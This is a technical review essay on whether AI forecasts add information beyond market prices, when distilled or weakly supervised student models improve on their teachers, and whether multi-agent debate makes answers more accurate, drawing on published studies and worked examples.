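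Newer models did no better, though the results don't show that models are getting worse. The corrected average gain fell by 0.004 nats a year, and models released in 2026 averaged −0.0024 nats. A true gain can't be negative, because a useless forecast can be given zero weight, so the fall probably reflects noise or too large a correction in the recent rounds, where only 40 to 100 market questions had resolved.

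These are averages over many models and prompts, so they could hide a few good forecasters. In a single round of 250 questions, a model would have to add about 0.016 nats to have an 80% chance of being detected. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest estimate of any model, 0.013 nats across all its rounds, but the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

Giving these models the market price made their forecasts more accurate, but it did not make them more informative beyond the price itself. In the July 2024 round, 46 combinations of model and prompt ran both with and without the price. The Brier score improved with the price for all 17 underlying models, typically by 0.033. The average information that the forecasts added to the price was close to zero in both conditions, at 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it.

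Superforecasters did better in that round, the only one for which ForecastBench has released human forecasts. The 23 who answered at least 20 market questions added an average of 0.091 nats, about 75 times the models' figure. On the 56 questions the superforecasters answered, the gap between them and the models was 0.087 nats, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The measure can therefore detect information in forecasts on this kind of question, so the models' near-zero result isn't just a fault in the method.

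The size of the gap is much less certain. Each superforecaster answered only about 28 market questions, too few for cross-fitting, so the estimate relies on an approximate correction for chance. The market price may also have been out of date. Vaticinus Research reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market on these questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 on nearly the same set. The most likely explanation is that Dominus used the price on the day the forecasts were due and Vaticinus Research used the price from ten days earlier. The superforecasters' median forecast beat the market by 0.044 in Vaticinus Research's figures but by only 0.017 in Dominus's. Ten days of news could therefore account for much of the information the superforecasters appeared to add.

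People can read that news, but ForecastBench's standard models can't use tools, although some of the prompts include news articles. Outside teams also submit systems that search the web. These added an average of 0.0040 nats, more than the standard models did, but the average drops to about zero without the best round. Vaticinus Research treats it as a hypothesis that research matters more than model size.

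### Has anything beaten the price?

Dominus tested whether any ForecastBench entry was more accurate than the market. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to get an interval for the difference between the entry's Brier score and the market's. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests kept the expected share of false findings at or below 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

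The market price in this test came from the due date, ten days later than the price in the prompts. The later price's Brier score is better by about 0.008, so an entry that copied the price in its prompt would have counted as worse than the market. Copying that older price would have scored 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored the same or lower and 69 scored higher, though many of the 69 may have been lucky or had more recent news.

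Two forecasters had better (lower) Brier scores than the due-date price, but neither difference passed the correction. A system from the company Cassi AI scored 0.022 lower than the market (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.017 lower (p = 0.017). An entry needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass on its own. With the same advantage over the market, Cassi's system would have needed roughly 2.3 times as many questions to reach that threshold.

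Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for these two, because other people had singled both out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi because it already led the leaderboard, largely on the same questions. Selecting the best of many entries therefore still lowers Cassi's p-value.

The institute's July 2026 finding that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters came from comparing Cassi's accuracy with that of the superforecasters, which showed no significant difference (p = 0.41). Dominus instead tested each of them against the market price. On market questions, they had similar advantages over the price, and neither advantage was significant after correction for 527 tests, so the two findings are compatible. The parity finding also covers dataset questions, which make up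 half of the overall score and have no market price.

Parity here means that the test found no difference, but it could easily have missed one. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Given the uncertainty in both advantages, a difference in Brier score on market questions would have to be about 0.035, twice the superforecasters' whole advantage over the price, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

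Published scores from different dates are also hard to compare. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the best AI at 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Newly resolved questions had raised the market's average error, which the scoring program adds to everyone's score. The index for the due-date price fell from 76.3 to 72.3 over the same period, so an index of 75.8 was worse than the price's in April but would have been better in August.

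In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity finding. It objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. *Not So Fast* also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as accurately as the market did. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A system that mostly copies the market would be expected to match its accuracy.

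More recent comparisons with people have also been close. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from significant (p = 0.935). Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. But a forecaster can match people's accuracy without adding any information to the market price. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would allow a comparison on the same questions at the same time.

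### When large departures are right

A model's departures may be valuable on some markets and harmful on others. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets. Each model made forecasts at five points between a market's opening and close, with and without web search, and never saw the price.

Claude Opus 4.5 with search was the most accurate model. Its Brier score was 6.8% worse than the market's, but its departures from the price must still have had some value. Of its 750 forecasts, 303 were more than 20 points from the price, so E[D²] was at least 303/750 × 0.04, or 0.016. Always answering 27%, the share of markets that resolved "yes", would give a Brier score of 0.197. If the market did at least that well, Claude's extra error was at most 6.8% of 0.197, or 0.013. This is less than E[D²], so λ is positive by the one-half rule. It was at least about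 0.09, and probably well above that, because many departures must have been much larger than 20 points.

Lee and colleagues also report a "win rate" for Claude's large departures from the market at different prices. This presumably means how often the outcome was on Claude's side of the price.

| Market price | Departures of more than 20 points | Win rate | Claude's Brier score compared with the price's |
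|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 68 | 80.9% | 48% lower |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 52 | 65.4% | 17% lower |
| Below 10%, or above 90% | 81 | 19.8% | 72% higher |

When the market price was near 50%, departures from it that added no information would have been right 40% to 60% of the time. Claude's departures were right 80.9% of the time, so Claude did better by departing from the price than by matching it.

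Claude's departures may have added some information even though only 19.8% of them were right. If a price is below 10%, a departure of more than 20 points has to be upward, and it is right only if the event happens. If the prices were correct, that would be less than 10% of the time. The same applies in reverse above 90%. So when Claude strongly disagreed, these markets were wrong at least about twice as often as their prices implied. If the departures were all about the same size, the published figures imply a λ of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Adopting Claude's forecasts would have been a serious mistake, but moving the price about a quarter of the way towards them would have helped.

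This evidence is only suggestive. The 81 cases include repeated forecasts of the same markets, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Very confident prices on Kalshi may also have been wrong just as often when Claude agreed with them. In that case, the departures would reflect a bias in the price rather than information about particular events.

Two other studies also found that AI forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%. In *Forecasting Future Language*, GPT-5.1's forecast and the market price were on opposite sides of 50% in 70 markets. GPT-5.1 was right in 22 of the 38 markets where the price was between 50% and 70%, but in only 6 of the other 32. Dominus's data show the same pattern for the average ForecastBench entry.

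How the models compared with the price also depended on the age of the market. Just after a market opened, Claude's Brier score was 17% lower than the price's, and three other models also did better than the price. Just before the close, Claude's score was 83% higher, and all ten models did much worse than the price. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few trades, so a model that searches the web can find public information that traders haven't yet used. Later the price includes much more information, and it keeps changing as news arrives.

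### Why the studies disagree

AIA Forecaster's gain of 0.005 in Brier score corresponds to very roughly 0.01 to 0.02 nats per forecast, about ten times what Vaticinus Research found for standard models. The most obvious reason is that AIA Forecaster ran many searches for each question, while the standard models had at most a few articles. In TimeSeek, search improved the overall score of all ten models, and Claude's error was 6.8% higher than the market's with search and 59% higher without it.

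The questions differed as well. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on it. AIA Forecaster's test included prices from up to 90 days before a market closed, and some from the day it opened, when prices are easier to improve on.

The studies also used different baselines. Vaticinus Research used a regression that corrected the price's bias before measuring what the model added, while AIA Forecaster, *Forecasting Future Language* and TimeSeek all used the raw price. This could matter a lot, because in one ForecastBench round, correcting the price alone lowered its Brier score from 0.056 to 0.047. That improvement is larger than AIA Forecaster's whole gain, though it was on different questions. Until someone repeats the AIA test with a corrected price, it remains unclear how much of the 0.33 weight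 reflects knowledge of the events.

Dominus's result doesn't conflict with AIA Forecaster's, because Dominus tests whether forecasters beat the market price, while AIA Forecaster tests whether a forecaster adds information to it. AIA Forecaster did worse than the price on liquid markets, so it would have failed Dominus's test. Some of the 442 entries that did worse than the market may also contain useful information, though the results for standard models suggest that most contain very little.

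Trading profits are closer to a test of added information than to a test of accuracy. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the price is 0.50, the forecast is 0.90 and the true probability is 0.60. The forecast is much less accurate than the price, but anyone who follows it and buys at 0.50 makes an average profit of 0.10 per contract. Here λ is (0.60 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 0.25.

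The connection is exact for one of their betting strategies, in which the size of each bet is proportional to the departure. A bet of size D on a contract priced at R earns D(Y − R), before fees and the effect of the bet on the price. The average profit is therefore the numerator of λ, and it is positive whenever λ is. A positive average profit, like a positive λ, can also come from a bias in the price. Gu and colleagues ran an AI forecaster with real money on Kalshi for a month and call the results encouraging, but the trial was short and one of them works for Kalshi.

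### Newer systems

A more recent system, when given the market price, may have forecast better than the price alone. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a written summary of the evidence and a current probability, and updates both after each search. Murphy tested it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 ForecastBench market questions from October and November 2025. With the price in its prompt, the agent had an index of 83.8, compared with 81.5 for the price alone (Brier scores of about 0.026 and 0.034).

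The agent's lead over the price was not statistically significant, and it came entirely from one of the two sets of 100 questions. The agent was 5.1 points ahead on the November set and 0.1 behind on the October set. Two other systems that used the price and could search, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, scored 1.9 and 0.6 points below the price on the one set each answered, and neither difference was significant. Murphy tested the agent on past events, and a check found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the retained search results. The price's Brier score was only 0.034, so a few leaked answers could account for much of the agent's gain.

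## When does a student model's departure from its teacher improve on the teacher?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. For each input the teacher gives a probability for every possible answer, such as 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "lynx" and 0.1 for "dog". Training then adjusts the student to reduce a penalty, usually

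−Σ p_teacher(y)·log p_student(y),

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. A student that minimised this penalty perfectly would be a copy of its teacher, with the same accuracy. If a student is more accurate than its teacher, then either the training stopped short of a perfect copy or the student learned from something besides the teacher's outputs.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the teacher. They measured fidelity partly by the share of test items on which both models give the same top answer. In their main experiments, they trained the students without true labels.

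When teacher and student were image-recognition networks with the same architecture, the student could be more accurate than the teacher. Training the student on extra, artificially generated images made it match the teacher more closely but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was the average of three networks, closer matching slightly raised the student's accuracy. An average of several networks is much more accurate than any one of them, so a student can lose more accuracy by departing from it.

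Later studies disagree about how fidelity relates to the benefit of distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varied the amount of training data and found that students with higher fidelity gained more. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested language models on reasoning tasks and found only a weak relationship. Neither result shows whether the departures were improvements, because a student can benefit from distillation and still be worse than its teacher.

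High agreement doesn't show that a student learned from its teacher, either. Stanton and colleagues point out that two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of items. They therefore compared each student's agreement with its teacher to that of a second student that had learned from a different teacher.

### Exaggerated confidence

In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) plotted, for each item, the log-odds that the student and the teacher gave to the teacher's top answer. They did this in more than 25 settings, using four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet) and four text datasets (MNLI, AGNews, QQP and IMDB).

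Most students' confidence was more extreme than their teacher's. When an image teacher's confidence was low, the student's tended to be even lower. This happened on the test data in all 18 image settings, though the effect was weak in some. Text students more often had even higher confidence where the teacher's was already high. The pattern did not hold in four text settings where the teacher and student had different designs.

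Students with the same design as their teacher were sometimes more accurate and sometimes less:

| Data | Teacher's test accuracy | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 with a fifth of the training labels changed at random | 69.8% | 72.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.0% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| QQP (pairs of questions) | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Their explanation is that gradient descent, which improves a model in many small steps, learns the strong patterns in the data before the faint ones. In linear regression, a model trained for time t has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of a pattern of strength s. Suppose one pattern has strength 1 and another 0.1, and teacher and student both train for time 3. The teacher learns 95% of the strong pattern and 26% of the faint one. The student learns the same fractions of what the teacher learned, so it ends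 up with 90% and 7%.

Losing the faint pattern makes the student more accurate if the pattern is mostly noise, such as the effect of wrong labels, and less accurate if it is real. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that distillation tends to hurt when the teacher has not fully learned its own training data, such as their ImageNet teacher, which got only 78% of its training images right. In a controlled test on CIFAR-100, students improved on a teacher that had fitted all its training labels but did worse than one that had fitted only half of them.

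### New information or a reshaped output?

If a student's probabilities were a fixed function of the teacher's, the student would add no information, just as the forecaster in the first section added none by changing every 0.7 to 0.8.

A curve of this kind is unlikely to explain the gains in accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers, the teacher is well calibrated, and the student lowers every probability of 0.55 to 0.45. The student would lose accuracy because it would reverse answers that are right 55% of the time. To gain accuracy, it has to reverse wrong answers more often than right ones in which the teacher was equally confident. With 100 possible answers, another explanation is that the teacher chooses some answers too often and the student corrects for this. Anyone could make that correction from the teacher's full set of probabilities.

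An encompassing test can separate these explanations if its baseline is a flexible prediction from the teacher's full set of probabilities. The tester should then repeat the test, replacing the student with a control network of the same design, trained on the original labels from different random starting weights. Networks with different starting weights make partly different errors, so each usually adds some information to the other. The tester should therefore attribute to distillation only the information the student adds beyond what the control adds.

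### A strong student with a weak teacher

The student can also be the more capable model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. A small model stood in for the human supervisor. They trained it on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on true labels to find its ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

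(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The students, which came from the GPT-4 family, beat their teachers in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

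Departures can be informative even when the recovered gap is zero. The language tasks had two possible answers, and on such tasks this can be true even if half or more of the departures are wrong.

Burns and colleagues also found that students imitated their teachers' errors. Student-teacher agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat at least a third of the teacher's errors. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

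When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point requires true labels. Another remedy rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student imitated fewer mistakes.

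### Errors corrected and right answers lost

It is tempting to judge a student by how many of its teacher's errors it corrects. But on a task with two answers, a student that guesses at random will correct half of them. It will also lose half of the teacher's right answers. If the teacher's accuracy is a, and the student is right on a fraction p of the items the teacher gets right and a fraction q of those it gets wrong, then

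acc(M) = a·p + (1 − a)·q.

The student is more accurate than the teacher only if the share of questions where it corrects the teacher's error, (1 − a)·q, exceeds the share where the teacher is right and it is wrong, a·(1 − p). The table shows three students of a teacher that is right 80% of the time.

| Student | Right where the teacher is right (p) | Right where the teacher is wrong (q) | Overall accuracy |
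|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Departs often | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Departs rarely | 95% | 30% | 82% |

The best of the three corrects the smallest share of errors. When there are two possible answers, departures are informative whenever q differs from 1 − p. This is true of every student in the table except the random guesser.

*Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports student and teacher success rates for AI agents that carry out simulated household tasks. The students were trained by on-policy distillation, in which the student acts and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each step. One student, from Google's Gemma family, began with a success rate of 16.5%, compared with 68.9% for its much larger teacher. The student peaked at 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued.

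At its peak, this student completed 94.5% of the tasks that its teacher usually completed and 57.4% of those that the teacher usually failed, compared with the teacher's own 4.7% on the latter group. The 4.7% is probably slightly too low, since some tasks will have landed in that group because the teacher was unlucky, but luck can't explain a difference of more than 50 points.

The later decline follows from the training objective. Whenever the student gives an action a higher probability than the teacher does, training lowers that probability, whether or not the action worked. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it succeeds 69% of the time. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it succeeds 10% of the time. If training improves the weak decision much faster than it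 worsens the strong one, the student's success rate rises to 82% before falling to the teacher's 69%. In the real experiment, the losses after the peak were concentrated on tasks that the teacher never completed.

### When the gain is at least the misfit

Under some conditions, a student's departures are certain to improve on its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the word misfit for the mean squared departure, E[D²], and prove that

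MSE(M) ≤ MSE(R) − E[D²].

The student's error is therefore lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit. If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. Measuring the misfit takes no true labels, so one could put a lower limit on the improvement without knowing a single correct answer. The theorem assumes that:

- the outputs are numbers, scored by squared error;
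- the student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set;
- the set contains the true function;
- the student finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher over all possible inputs, which in practice would take unlimited data.

The set is convex if, for example, engineers freeze most of a pretrained network and train only its final linear layer.

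For the proof, let Y be the true function. Both M and Y are in the set, so every function between them is too. Moving a small fraction t of the way from M to Y gives M + t(Y − M). This can't be closer to R than M is, because M is the closest function in the set:

E[(D + t(Y − M))²] ≥ E[D²].

Expanding the square, cancelling E[D²] and dividing by t gives

2E[D(Y − M)] + t·E[(Y − M)²] ≥ 0.

As t shrinks to zero the second term disappears, so E[D(Y − M)] can't be negative. Since Y − M = (Y − R) − D, this means that

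E[(Y − R)D] ≥ E[D²].

Dividing by E[D²] turns the left side into λ, the best fraction of each departure to add to the teacher's answer, so λ ≥ 1. This means the student's departures are not too large on average and may be too small. The theorem is equivalent to the condition λ ≥ 1, because the student's gain over the teacher is E[D²](2λ − 1), which is at least E[D²] exactly when λ ≥ 1.

If the set consists of all linear functions, the student can move away from the truth as well as towards it without leaving the set. Repeating the argument with a negative t gives E[D(Y − M)] = 0, so λ is 1 and the gain equals the misfit. Charikar and colleagues trained only a final linear layer in their main experiments and found that the gain was close to the misfit.

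Even so, a λ of 1 doesn't prove that the student adds information. Suppose the input x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the true answer is x, and the teacher answers x³. A student that can only fit straight lines will learn 0.6x. Its mean squared error is 0.053, compared with the teacher's 0.076, and λ is 1. But the cube root of the teacher's answer is x, so the teacher's output already contained all the information in the student's.

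### What fails when an assumption fails

If the student's set doesn't contain the truth, its departures from the teacher can add error and nothing else. If the teacher is always right and the student is too simple to match it, Y − R is zero on every item, so λ is 0 and the student's error equals the misfit. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the two models, which inverted their plots of gain against misfit. The plots also inverted without a swap when they cut the pretraining data, because the larger network then learned a worse representation of the inputs than the smaller one did, and its departures made it worse than its teacher. A large misfit can therefore mean a large gain or a large loss, and you can't tell which from the student's size alone.

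If the set of functions the student can learn is not convex, the one closest to the teacher can be less accurate than the teacher. Suppose that the true answer is 1, the teacher says 0.4, and the student can only answer 0 or 1. The student will choose 0, because it is closer to 0.4. Its squared error is then 1, compared with the teacher's 0.36, and λ is −1.5. If the student could give any answer from 0 to 1, it would copy the teacher's 0.4 and have the same error. However, in experiments with three common kinds of non-convex set, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain still roughly matched the misfit.

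Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly. Charikar and colleagues trained a strong model to predict three properties of molecules, using labels from weaker models. In all 24 combinations of property and weak teacher that they list, the student's average error was higher than the theorem's limit. On one dataset, the error was 1.07 and the limit was 0.90. An error above the limit means λ was below 1, but many of the students may still have beaten their teachers, because that requires only a λ above 1/2.

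Two papers extend the theorem beyond squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a version for classification that uses the log score instead of squared error and measures misfit by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. KL divergence depends on which model comes first, and the theorem needs the opposite order from ordinary training, so it doesn't cover most distilled classifiers. To relax the convexity requirement, they let the student be a weighted average of k models, with an error term that vanishes as k grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also proves gains at least as large as the disagreement under certain assumptions, and warns against training the student so long that it fits the weak teacher's errors.

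### Shared, unique and combined information

Partial information decomposition describes more precisely what a teacher and a student each know. Dissanayake, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition*, apply it to the internal representations of the two models. It divides their joint information about the outcome into four parts:

- redundant information, which both have;
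- information unique to the teacher;
- information unique to the student;
- synergy, which is available only to someone who has both.

Each model's total information is the redundant part plus its own unique part. To someone who already has the teacher's output, the student therefore adds its unique information plus the synergy.

Suppose the outcome is two fair coin tosses and the teacher outputs the result of the first. A student that also outputs the first result adds nothing, because its one bit of information is redundant, while a student that outputs the second result adds one bit of unique information.

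As an example of synergy, suppose the outcome is a single fair coin toss. The teacher reports only whether it matched a second, unrelated toss, and the student reports the second toss. Neither report alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. The student adds one bit, or 0.693 nats, all of it synergy. In practice, a student whose own answers are poor might still show which of its teacher's answers to distrust.

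Dissanayake and colleagues leave synergy out of their measure of how much a student still has to learn from its teacher, because in this example the teacher's output is not informative by itself. A test of departures should include synergy, because the person using the test has both outputs. The four parts are harder to estimate than the total. The decomposition gives only three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition for one part, and there are several competing definitions.

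### Where the extra information comes from

A student's pretraining can give it information that its teacher's answer doesn't reveal. The student can also gain such information by averaging out the teacher's errors or by learning from true labels or outcomes.

Pretraining is the most likely source of the students' improvement over their teachers in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. The larger models could already do many of the tasks, so the weak labels mainly had to indicate which task to perform. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies this source mathematically. Burns and colleagues caution that the pretraining data included human work of a much higher standard than the weak teachers', which may have made it unusually easy for the students to outperform them. A model with superhuman abilities would not have seen examples of superhuman work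 during pretraining.

A student that learns only from its teacher can still add information to the teacher's answer to a question by averaging in the teacher's answers to many other questions. Suppose a teacher sees nine wordings of each yes-or-no question and gets each wording right 70% of the time, independently. A student that treats the nine wordings as the same question will learn the teacher's most common answer, which is right 90% of the time. But if the teacher has a misconception that affects all nine, the student will learn it too. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work that attributes the remaining gap between weakly supervised students and those trained on true labels to inherited errors of this kind.

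A student averages out its teacher's errors only if something prevents it from copying them. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that in linear regression a student can beat a teacher with the same capacity and training method, without early stopping. Whether it does depends on how many teacher-labelled examples it sees, because it learns too little from too few and can reproduce the teacher's noise if it sees too many. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found the problem with too many examples in real language models, where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

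The length of training can have the same effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple image network and finds that with plenty of data the student corrects wrong labels early in training and can get worse later. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in a simplified type of network the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth can reduce the student's to a hundredth. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

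True labels are the most direct source of improvement over a teacher. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters partly on real text and partly on a teacher's predictions of the next word. Even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and less training raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 1.3%, relative to training on real text alone. Training only on a teacher's predictions was generally worse than the mixture. But the student would have beaten this teacher anyway, since it scored 40.1% without any teacher and the teacher scored 37.8%. The result therefore shows that a weak teacher can add something to true labels, but it is little evidence about whether the student's departures improve on the teacher.

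Training can also use true outcomes to preserve a student's good departures. Zhong and colleagues changed their training method to ignore the teacher whenever the student had completed the task and the teacher gave the student's action a lower probability than the student did. They also kept the probability of these actions from falling too low. The student's final success rate was up to 15.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary distillation, and up to 20.0 points higher than the teacher's. *Dr. OPD* (2026) similarly adjusts how closely the student follows the teacher based on whether the student's answers are correct. With this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter student beat its 4-billion-parameter teacher on average across a set of mathematics tests.

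A tester can find out which source matters in a given case by removing them one at a time. Training the student from random weights removes pretraining, and withholding true labels and outcomes leaves it only the teacher's outputs to learn from. If the student still adds information after both changes, and adds more than the control network does, the most likely explanation is that it averages across the teacher's answers.

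## Do the answers that debate changes become more accurate?

Researchers use "debate" for two practices. In one, called multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, the majority vote becomes the group's answer. The reference is the majority vote on their first answers, which the group could have submitted without debating.

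Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. The reference is the answer the judge gives without the debate, or after hearing a single adviser.

### Counting the changes

Suppose that the first majority vote is right on 700 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions and that debate changes 120 of the answers.

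| First vote | Vote after debate | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 655 |
| Right | Wrong | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 25 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 225 |

Debate raises the score from 700 to 705 correct answers, which is not a statistically significant gain (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.7). Of the 120 answers that debate changed, only 45 (37.5%) had been right. Because 70% of all first answers were right, about 84 would have been right if debate had changed 120 answers at random. A change is therefore a strong warning that the first answer may be wrong, but the new answers are hardly better, with 41.7% of them right.

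A 3–2 vote is less reliable than a 5–0 vote, and debate is more likely to overturn it. The tester should therefore compare changed and unchanged answers among questions with the same vote split.

### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little benefit from multi-agent debate. In its model, each agent attaches a weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. This is Bayesian updating of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities.

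Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer, A its total weight and N the number of agents. If c of them give the right answer, the new belief is

p′ = (A·p + c) / (A + N).

If the agents are identical, each is right with probability p, so the expected value of c is N·p and

E[p′] = (A·p + N·p) / (A + N) = p.

If five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the only wrong one, their belief in the right answer is 0.60. It rises to 0.73 if all five give the right answer and falls to 0.47 if only one does. The average over all possible outcomes stays at 0.60, which makes the sequence of beliefs a martingale.

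The result concerns the average agent, and the group's vote can become less accurate. In this example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before debate and 67.5% of the time after one round. By then all five agents have heard the same five answers, so their errors are no longer independent.

The model assumes that a wrong answer from a peer counts as much as a right one. Agents learn from how many peers gave each answer, not from the peers' arguments, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. If right answers came with better reasons and counted 1.5 times as much as wrong ones, three right answers and two wrong ones would raise an agent's belief in the right answer from 0.60 to 0.64. So debate could still improve accuracy, but only if something in it favours right answers, and experiments have to test whether this happens with real models.

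It also assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears, itself included. This holds for identical agents that all hear one another but not for mixed groups. If an agent with a belief of 0.8 debates two agents with beliefs of 0.4, its belief should fall and theirs should rise. If all three hear one another and have the same total weight, the group's average belief still doesn't change.

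### Voting against debating

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate averaged 73.8%, and a vote on the agents' first answers averaged 76.9%. Voting led because of one arithmetic test, where it scored 99% and that form of debate scored 76%. Without that test, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting averaged 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%.

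The experiments support the broader claim that most of the benefit comes from voting better than they support the theorem. The agents' average accuracy barely changed on several benchmarks, but on a logic test the Qwen agents fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, the Llama agents rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first two rounds.

Some of the gains earlier studies reported from debate may come from how researchers extracted the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an older extraction method. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to state their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. A transition table counts an answer as corrected even if it was already right and debate only put it in a form the extraction method could read.

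Groups of different models can do worse than the theorem predicts. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. After two rounds of debate, all ten groups voted less accurately than they had at first on a test of common sense, as did seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group with one Llama agent and two agents from the weaker Mistral model fell from 40% to 28%. Many of the other differences were a point or two, which is within the margin of error.

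Individual agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it. Telling them they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't help.

### How much would have changed anyway?

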